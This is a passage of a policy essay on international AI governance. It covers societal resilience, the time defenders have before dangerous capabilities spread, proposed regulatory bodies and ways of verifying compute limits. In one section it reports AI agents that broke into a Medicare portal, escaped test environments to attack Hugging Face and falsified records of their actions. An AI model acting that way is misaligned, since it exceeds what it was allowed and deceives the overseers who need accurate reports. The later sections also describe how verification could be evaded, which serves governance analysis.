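3. Someone uses it in a potentially harmful way.
4. That use causes an initial harm.
5. The initial harm leads to wider damage.

Most AI policy acts on the first two steps, for instance by making models refuse dangerous requests or by limiting who can use them. Adaptation takes those steps as given and acts on the other three. Society can avoid the harmful use by making it harder or riskier, defend against it so that it does less initial harm, and remedy that harm before it spreads.

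Bernardi and colleagues apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. To avoid an attack on a power grid, states can agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and grid operators can get better at spotting intruders early. To defend the grid, operators can use AI to find and patch weak points and can warn each other about attacks. If the power still fails, backup generators keep hospitals running, engineers follow a restart procedure they have practised, and compensation schemes spread the cost.

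None of these measures has to be perfect. If avoidance stops half of the attacks, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedies prevent 70% of the damage from those that succeed, only 3% of the original damage remains (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03). But AI may also increase the number of attacks, and 33 times as many would bring total damage back to about its original level. The calculation also assumes that the three layers fail independently, which they would not if one attack disabled both the grid and the communications that engineers need to restart it.

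Society therefore has to keep updating its defences. Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. They call the capacity to keep this cycle going "resilience". The first step relies heavily on information from developers, including reports on large training runs, dangerous capabilities and incidents. This form of adaptation needs some regulation to secure that information. Bernardi and colleagues also call for international cooperation. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI and worry that readers will take it for a replacement.

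Defenders can also intervene at several points in a biological attack, because an attacker has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not attackers use AI. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as rough ideas and says she is not an expert in the field.

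All of this would be hard for governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for the United States is that the president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, while resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government is not good at. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes resilience as still the most neglected defence against AI risks in November 2026. Critics who doubt that governments could run an international regulator therefore have to explain why the same governments would manage to build resilience.

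### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer is a way of thinking about how much time defenders have. Once a developer shows that a capability is possible, others can usually reproduce it for less and less money. The table shows this for a capability that first costs $100 million to train.

| Fall in cost | After one year | After three years | Time to reach $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every two years | $32 million | $3.2 million | 6 years |
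| Fourfold a year | $25 million | $1.6 million | 5 years |
| Tenfold a year | $10 million | $100,000 | 3 years |

In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited the slowest of these rates. It also fits an example from Bernardi and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Costs may well be falling faster now, so the other two rates are worth considering.

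For misuse, however, training cost now matters less than how soon someone publishes an equivalent model, because a terrorist group can use that model instead of training its own. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between frontier capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most. This roughly matches the 80,000 Hours estimate that the best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, are about six months behind the best American ones. Even if costs fell fourfold a year, a $100 million model would cost $50 million to reproduce after six months. By then, an open-weight equivalent could already have ended the buffer.

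Controls on the original developer are of little use once a capable model runs on local hardware. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* explains that nobody can then detect that someone is using the model to work on a weapon, or enforce the model's safeguards. The article concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough for this kind of misuse.

A lag of six months is only a rough guide to any particular danger. An open-weight model could match frontier models in coding and still be well behind in virology, or its developer could remove the most dangerous knowledge before releasing the model. The buffer can also be shorter if thieves steal a model or users get around the safeguards on a commercial one. Companies use new models internally before they release them, which could give defenders extra time, but only if the companies tell them what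 is coming.

How much the buffer helps depends on how long a defence takes to build. If the buffer is 6 months and a software fix takes 1 month, defenders can finish before most attackers get the capability. If replacing a hospital network takes 24 months, the hospitals are exposed for 18 months. Delaying open-weight releases by a year would cut that exposure to 6 months, as would starting the work a year earlier because of a good forecast. Delaying releases after the defence is ready adds no protection.

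Toner opposes indefinite efforts to keep a capability from spreading, but she supports limited delays and better forecasting as ways of gaining time. This leaves more room for an international agreement than the title of her essay suggests. A delay works only if every developer with the capability observes it, because a single publication is enough to spread it. An agreement among the few leading countries on when to publish dangerous capabilities could help adaptation considerably, and it would be much less demanding than a permanent ban.

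### When societies can learn from disasters

Even a short buffer may be acceptable if people learn from the first attack how to limit the next one. Suppose the first cyberattack costs $10 billion and the lessons from each attack halve the damage of the next. However many attacks follow, the total stays below $20 billion, twice the cost of the first, so an expensive prevention scheme might not be worth it.

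The total damage depends on how well people learn. If each event reduces the damage from the next by only 10%, the total approaches 10L. If the lesson spreads so slowly that every event happens twice before anyone reacts, halving gives a limit of 4L instead of 2L. Such a delay is a real possibility when a company takes 83 days to tell a government about a break-in, as OpenAI did in Australia. Learning also has to reduce the damage faster than better models increase it. If better models double the potential damage each time, halving it keeps every event at L, so the total grows for as long as the events continue.

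Learning from the first disaster does not help a society that cannot recover from it. Preparation can still help. People can harden systems, require human approval for decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, and learn from smaller accidents that come before it. The case for relying on adaptation therefore depends heavily on whether the worst failures would follow milder ones that people notice and understand.

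Some harms are in between. Bernardi and colleagues mention sudden job losses that lead to political instability, which could be much harder to reverse than the job losses were to manage.

### Risks that may come only once

Defenders of adaptation disagree about which risks are irrecoverable. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of bad actors with powerful tools but none of machines smarter than people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control. She is also pessimistic about misuse if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once.

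Thierer accepts that autonomous weapons could do catastrophic, irreversible harm and might need some precautionary rules. For superintelligence, he mostly doubts that limits could be enforced. Code is easy to copy, compute has countless legitimate uses, and he expects governments that are spending heavily on AI to ignore any call to stop. He also notes that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme. These are reasons to expect that a treaty would be evaded, but even a partly evaded treaty could give safety researchers more time if it slowed the largest training runs.

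Broughel accepts that society may get only one chance with an existential risk, which seems to favour prevention, but he argues that a ban could stop careful developers and leave the technology to rogue states or terrorists. He then compares prevention with resilience in eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence. He finds resilience better in four and says either strategy could be better in the other four, so he concludes that resilience should be the default.

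The table does not support that much. In two of the four scenarios where resilience wins, such AI is impossible or harmless, so there is nothing to prevent. In the other two, Broughel assumes that the desired outcome is infeasible, so prevention could not work. He also leaves the choice open when the risk is existential and a solution is feasible at low cost, where most people would surely want prevention. Counting scenarios is of little use without some idea of how likely each one is and how much is at stake.

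Narayanan and Kapoor say the most speculative danger they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues something its developers and users did not intend. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid either was on course to hit or wasn't, and astronomers resolved the question with further measurements.

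The comparison supports research, but it doesn't show that waiting is safe. A 2% chance that reflects ignorance is as good a reason to prepare as a 2% chance that reflects randomness, at least until the measurements are available. Astronomers had years to observe the asteroid again before anyone had to act, whereas AI developers may build a dangerous system before researchers know it is dangerous.

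They are optimistic mainly because organisations extend trust gradually. A system that takes commands too literally would fail in small tasks long before anyone gave it important ones. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and expect AI to help developers detect it. They also think that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it.

The incidents of summer 2026 count against that last claim. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was in an internal test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from their test environments, so none of them had to earn anyone's trust first. In other respects, the incidents fit their view quite well, because the failures came early, the damage was recoverable, and people found out. But some of the agents had found ways to falsify records of what they had done, and more capable systems might do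 that well enough that people wouldn't notice the early failures.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) has since written that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition matters more for safety than for jobs, because rapid self-improvement could shorten the buffer and mean that people see fewer small failures before a large one.

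In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that the two kinds of danger call for conflicting policies. Open-weight models spread defensive tools and limit the power of a few companies, but they could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models cautiously while staying ready to change course. That approach would suit a policy governments could reverse, such as a subsidy, but a government that changes its mind about open-weight models can stop only future releases. It cannot take back models people have already downloaded.

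## How the proposed international bodies would work

Most of the proposed international bodies would be fairly weak, though critics of a global AI regulator tend to have a very powerful one in mind. The proposals range from a body that could only publish reports to one that would allow its members, as a last resort, to destroy data centres in countries that never joined.

### A scientific panel

A Commission on Frontier AI is the least demanding of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023. Its experts would try to agree on what frontier models can do, how dangerous they are and what might make them safer. Any state could join easily, because the commission could not require anything of its members. It would also be quick to set up. The UN already has a 40-member panel on AI, which presented its first findings in July 2026.

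Such a panel could help governments that disagree about the odds of a disaster, but it might be too slow. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a warning from the UN's own panel that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. A panel also depends heavily on AI companies, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. Climate scientists, by comparison, can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission.

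Accascina (2026) argues in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that the UN deals with AI only after it reaches society, and that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. British and American government institutes already test frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. He asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance.

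### Shared testing and standards

An agency that ran or coordinated such tests for everyone would need somewhat more power. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Its name recalls the IAEA, but its role would be much less intrusive than nuclear inspection. It would support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments build up their regulators, and give states a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, and Chesterman and Hall don't ask for it to have the right to inspect companies.

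The proposed bodies would start with a coalition of willing states, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, along with scientific institutions and "responsible companies". The United States and China could join later. This avoids waiting for a universal treaty, but the first members would host few of the most important AI developers, so the bodies would have to rely on American and Chinese companies choosing to cooperate.

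The members could get some leverage from their markets. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's suggestion that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU states admit only companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. An AI company might give up one small market to avoid these requirements, but probably not all of those markets at once. The requirements would also have to cover internal use, or they would miss cases like the Medicare breach.

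Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends a body of similar strength, modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It would work on technical safety rules and leave export controls and access to compute to smaller groups of states. It would also copy aviation's separation of accident investigation from legal liability. Pilots and airlines can report near misses without fear that a court will use the reports against them, though regulators still punish gross negligence. With similar protection, OpenAI might have told Australia about the Medicare breach sooner. Governments may be reluctant to give that protection to a company whose agent has just broken into their systems.

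### Certifying states

Certification would put trade behind the standards. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would check two things about each state: whether its laws contain the agreed minimum standards, and whether its regulators can enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies. In the version they sketch, each state would license:

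- models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros);
- companies that train with more than a set amount of compute, which would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules before;
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects and would have to account for their chips.

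The first and third thresholds are not closely matched, because a company could use a data centre just small enough to need no licence and still train a model that needs one. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the practical speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023. A data centre with 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Ten such centres could do ten times as much in the same period if the connections between them were fast enough. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators consider the location of chips and the speed of their connections. They also expect the computation threshold to need regular updates. Frontier models in 2026 take far more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so a body that kept the 2023 figure would be licensing many fairly ordinary models.

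Members could refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could stop selling that state chips. In the stronger version, a state must write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. A common weakness of treaties is that punishing a violator usually takes political effort, which each state would rather leave to the others. The stronger version would reduce this problem by making punishment automatic, so that a state would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it. However, this version would be harder to launch, and if one large market left, others might follow.

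The organisation would not send its own inspectors to leading developers unless the developers' governments invited them, because inspectors could learn how the best models work and take that knowledge to rival states. But without that knowledge, the organisation may write poor standards. A state could partly solve this by recommending a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. Rival states might well suspect that such a standard served the interests of the state that recommended it.

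The plan covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. A government could therefore avoid the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

Trager (2026) has since described a version that states could build in months. A summit or a meeting of ministers would found it by declaration. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, this way in 1989, with a short paragraph. The new body's standards might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They might also require strict oversight, and a way for people to stop the process, whenever AI is used to build better AI. The body could check whether the United States makes companies report incidents by reading American law instead of sending inspectors to California. It could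 check whether companies obey by collecting data from firms that supply computing power and by making information-sharing agreements with developers.

The timetable seems plausible for founding the body but optimistic for the trade restrictions, because most of them would need new national laws. In 2023, Trager and colleagues allowed six months after a summit to agree on the body's structure, before any work on the standards.

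The restrictions could hurt even the strongest countries. Trager points out that the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea could withhold memory, and Taiwan and Japan could withhold materials. He expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. But South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, and it is hard to imagine them cutting off American companies over Congress's failure to pass a safety law. The threat is much more believable against a medium-sized country than against the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

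### An inspectorate

An inspectorate would check companies as well as laws. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, called for an authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to Regroup Playbook, it could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed their models. Stubb says he would prefer a UN agency of this kind, and Accascina also cites the IAEA as a precedent.

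Few supporters of an international AI agency explain in detail how the system of nuclear oversight would apply to AI. Presumably a state would sign a treaty, declare its large data centres and training runs, and let inspectors check the declarations. If the inspectors found a serious breach, the agency would report it to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions.

The main advantage of international inspection is that inspectors can check whether governments enforce their laws. A government could pass every required law and then quietly exempt its favourite company. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA, compared its work to the inspection of lifts. He doubted that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift would be as credible as one from an outside inspector.

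Trager and colleagues give several reasons to expect trouble. Under the main nuclear treaty, the IAEA's inspections check the claims of countries without nuclear weapons, but with AI, the leading powers most need checking. They would have to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable companies, and trade secrets would probably leak. Referral to the Security Council is also slow and political. Setting up the agency would take time too, since Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 and it was founded in 1957. The cost of training a dangerous model could fall a lot in four years.

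### A country outside the body

Certification and inspection differ most clearly when a state that never joined does something the members fear. For example, a company in such a state might train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the threshold, which would take about a month on 100,000 chips of the kind described above.

Under certification, the restrictions begin before the training run, because members refuse to sell advanced chips or rent computing power to the state while it has no certificate. If members have done this for several years, the company may never get 100,000 chips. But if the company bought the chips before the body existed, the restrictions would not stop this training run.

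The body has no right to information while the model is training, so it may not learn about the model until the company announces it. Members then block products that use the model, and the company loses most of its foreign customers. Its government can win those customers back by passing the required laws and showing that it enforces them, without letting in foreign inspectors. But if the company publishes the model's weights, people in member states can download them, and customs officers will struggle to tell which products contain the model. The trade restrictions also don't stop the state's own army from using the model.

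Under an inspection system, the agency can do very little by itself about a state that has signed nothing, because its inspectors have no right to enter. It can gather satellite pictures and intelligence from its members and take the case to the UN Security Council. If the state is a permanent member of the Council, or has a close ally that is, a veto probably ends the matter. Otherwise, the Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, which would be harder to evade than a boycott by certified states alone.

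Inspection would seem much better than certification at catching a state that had joined and then cheated. Inspectors might notice an undeclared data centre, or undeclared work at a declared one, before the training finished. A certifying body might find out only at its next review of the country's regulators, unless a cloud company's data revealed the project sooner.

The two designs could also be combined. Trager and colleagues mention admitting some states to the trade arrangements only if they accept monitoring of their companies, but warn that this would be controversial and could make certification less attractive.

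### A joint laboratory

In AI policy, a "CERN model" usually means a treaty-based consortium that pools money, shares facilities and oversees high-risk technology, as NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* explains. Ho and colleagues described two versions. An AI Safety Project would give safety researchers the compute and model access they need. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced models and distribute them to countries that might otherwise lack them.

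A safety laboratory needs money and cooperation but hardly any power over states. Its biggest problem is that companies have the best models and employ many of the best researchers. Ho and colleagues worried that such a project could draw safety researchers away from companies, where they may be most useful.

Building frontier models jointly could reduce the danger or increase it. If each frontier project adds the same chance of disaster, a joint laboratory that replaced two national projects would halve the risk, while one that competed with them would raise it by half. To get the benefit, governments would have to close or absorb their own companies' projects, a far greater commitment than funding a laboratory. Doing so would also concentrate power in whoever ran the single remaining project.

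### A treaty to ban superintelligence

Under Miotti's plan, set out in Persuasion, the United States would first ban superintelligence at home and then seek an agreement with other countries. Each party would prevent anyone from developing it on its territory. If an outsider tried, the parties could respond with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between intelligence services. He thinks this could work because few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Senator Bernie Sanders supports a similar ban and in September 2026 urged Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate one, according to NDTV's *"Pause AI": US Senator To Trump, Xi* (2026).

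Inspectors can't test for superintelligence until someone has built it, and by then it may be too late, so a treaty needs a warning sign they can measure earlier. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that uses computing power as that sign. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in facilities the coalition could monitor.

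The limit of 16 chips looks extreme, but it follows fairly naturally from the other two numbers.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

A hidden group of 16 chips would need five years to reach the banned level, so the coalition could tolerate missing a few such groups, but not a data centre with 1,000 chips.

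Better algorithms would undermine these limits, much as falling costs would undermine a spending threshold. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would then tell some scientists what they may not study, which is close to the control of science that Thierer fears. The draft goes furthest on enforcement, allowing members to sabotage or destroy the hardware of a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has signed, if sanctions and other measures fail.

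Miotti concedes that the opportunity may be brief, because within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. Supporters see this as a reason to hurry, but it could also be a reason to doubt that a ban would last. In a piece published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir asks whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. A ban would freeze their lead in models that are already legal, so China would probably want something in return.

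AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a less drastic way to slow development, in which the United States and China would give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Such a deal could limit the pace without deciding in advance whether anyone may ever build superintelligence.

### What the AI companies propose

OpenAI's recent proposals for international bodies are mostly weaker than the inspectorate its leaders wanted in 2023. In May 2026 it backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses.

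In July, Altman proposed "a US-led international forum" (quoted in Wright, *America First*, 2026). Countries that followed its standards would get stable access to the most advanced models. The forum could also supervise laboratories, so that commercial pressure did not push them into a dangerous race, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026). This resembles certification, except that members would withhold models, either along with chips or instead of them. The US government had shown a month earlier that it could cut foreigners off from an American model, so the threat would be credible. But it would work only against customers, because nobody can punish OpenAI by denying it access to its own models. Supervising the laboratories would take a separate power, which in practice would have to come from the US government.

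By September the emphasis had moved to measurement. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and a common way to report incidents, again with the United States in the lead. National safety institutes would work together on how to evaluate models and oversee automated research. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these standards would not automatically create licences or a duty to get approval before release.

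Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a different approach that month. His plan in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has three steps and needs no new international body:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks.
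3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The second step may need waivers from American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The third step is the vaguest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published two months later, describes it as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

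Many critics distrust rules that come from the AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, describes the institutions proposed by Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as "pre-designed by the regulated". According to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of using regulatory monopolies to preserve American dominance.

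Whether the leading companies would gain depends on the kind of limit. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival. If a rule halves everyone's speed, Anthropic's lead grows to a year. If a rule instead caps how capable anyone's AI can be, the rival catches up. Amodei seems to mean something closer to the first kind, since he writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage or the American lead. His critics, especially those in China, therefore have a point. The plan could still be a good one, because a rule can help Anthropic and make AI safer at the same time. But the possible benefit to Anthropic is a good reason to let someone other than the companies choose the limits.

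### One central body or several

Most of these proposals could coexist, and to some extent they already do. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to examine whether that is a problem. They argue that a central body has more political weight, avoids duplicated work, and makes it easier for poor countries to take part, because those countries need to send experts to only one set of meetings. When there are several bodies, states and companies can choose whichever suits them best.

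A central body tends to be slow and hard to change. Strict rules also drive states away, so rules that every state accepts are usually weak. Stokel-Walker reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, described agreement among its 193 members as "almost impossible". Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having none.

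Some defenders of a looser system support it on its merits, not just as a fallback. Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) argues that countries can coordinate without uniform rules, provided that their different methods achieve equivalent results. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* favours a network of national and independent institutes, comparing it to the internet, which has no central controller. It also acknowledges that under the present arrangement, institutions develop separate methods and then can't easily compare their findings.

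Whether one global body or a smaller group with stricter rules works best probably depends on the task. Incident reports are much more useful if everyone uses the same definitions, and states give up very little by agreeing on them, so one body makes sense for reporting. For limits on frontier training, strict rules are more important than wide membership, since the few countries that can do such training matter far more than the rest. Trager and colleagues think global standards could coexist with stricter ones among allies.

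States could start with a modest standards body, which Trager expects to lay the foundations for stronger measures. The warning from Cihon, Maas and Kemp suggests that governments might instead point to that body as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Much may depend on how the body can gain new powers. If every member has to agree, it will stay about as weak as its most reluctant member wants. Binding majority votes would allow it to grow stronger, but the United States and China would be much less likely to join.

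## Can compliance be verified?

States are unlikely to limit their own AI developers unless they can find out whether their rivals are doing the same. The sites used for the largest training runs are fairly easy to find because they use as much electricity as a city. It is much harder to find out what the computers inside are doing, or whether there are smaller, undeclared sites.

### What has to be checked

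MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification lists three things governments would need to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Governments would also need to know how companies deploy the models, since a model that is harmless as a chatbot may be dangerous as an agent with access to other computers.

A state could cheat by lying about what a declared data centre does or by keeping a data centre secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification is only about as strong as its weakest part. Perfect records from every declared site would be of little use if a rival had a large undeclared one.

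Most proposals for verifying compliance start with chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it. Chips are also physical objects, so they are harder to copy than data and algorithms.

Technology is not always the main obstacle. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 tools of the nuclear inspectorate with possible equivalents for AI. She judged how hard each would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

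- A public database of news, company announcements, patents and shipping data is highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reports from developers, for instance on their compute use, are moderately feasible.
- Compulsory inventories of the hardware in each data centre have low feasibility, because no international body can demand them.

These judgements come from one analyst, but they suggest that the easiest tools to introduce are the weakest against a company with something to hide, because they rely largely on what companies choose to publish.

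### Who holds the chips

A registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip. It would reveal how much computing power each company and government has, which some of them would rather keep secret. Registering new chips looks feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

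Someone would then have to check that the chips are at their registered locations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten ways to check compliance with American export controls. These methods could also help to monitor an international agreement. The table gives the paper's ratings for five location checks, with the main weakness of each.

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
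|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Fairly established | Low | Low | Forged papers and resale |
| Inspection on site | Established | High | High | Cost, and fake equipment |
| Live video tour | Fairly established | Medium | Medium | Faked video |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | New | High | Medium | Needs a complete registry |
| Timing of a chip's replies | New | High | Low | Chips in transit or storage |

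The timing check estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server sends a message that only one chip can answer correctly, because the chip contains a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can be at most about 500 km away. Engineers have built a basic prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version. A network of servers might cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for the chip industry. The check reveals only a chip's rough location, not what it is computing, and someone who stole the key or took over a server could fake the result.

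Inspectors can be fooled too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with false labels.

A bigger problem is the chips that companies sold before any registry existed. Koopmanschap and Barten start from public estimates of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The public estimates may be off by about that much. In April 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that produced them, corrected an error that had inflated its total by the computing power of about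 a million H100 chips.

### How visible is a frontier training run?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips and that their performance was doubling every nine months. If that rate held from April 2025 to December 2026, performance grew about 4.7-fold, which would take a system from 100,000 H100-equivalents to about 470,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt each. The large system would therefore draw about 470 MW, roughly half the output of a big nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work per watt, so it could draw much less. If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the system would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months of training.

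| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
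| 470,000 | 470 MW | Cooling and power supply on the scale of a city | 90 minutes | 2 months |

Satellite images seem to reveal data centres reliably down to about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample of images and missed all the smaller ones. They warn that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Electricity records can help if the local utility cooperates, but they don't show by themselves that a site is used for AI, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads.

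These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A site with 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in under a year.

How well a treaty can be checked depends heavily on where it sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban training runs above a set number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Satellites and chip counts could probably catch most violations of a 10²⁷ limit. They could not reliably enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, because 1,000 chips with cooling equipment like a hospital's could reach it in a month.

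Nearly complete control of chips has the same weakness. *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a proposed deal between the United States and China, says that auditors could place at least 98.5% of China's chips in inspected data centres. If China had the equivalent of 1.12 million H100 chips, about 17,000 would remain outside. Together, these would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁷ operations but less than two days to perform 10²⁴.

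### Why compute thresholds weaken

Even a well-chosen threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁵ in three years. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, around the smallest that satellites can spot, could then train it in less than four months.

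Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to keep widening their surveillance, as Toner warns. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If governments instead raised the threshold as the frontier advanced, the runs it covered would stay visible, but it would let through models with abilities that had seemed dangerous a few years earlier.

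Developers can also spread training over many sites. The 470,000 H100-equivalents in the estimate above would fit into 47 sites of 10,000 each. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that spreading training out loses little efficiency, so that its conclusions hold even if doing so becomes easy. Searching for large buildings would then be much less useful. A chip registry would be affected less, because it would still show that chips were missing, wherever they were. But public counts may be unable to place about a million H100-equivalents, well above the 470,000 in the estimate.

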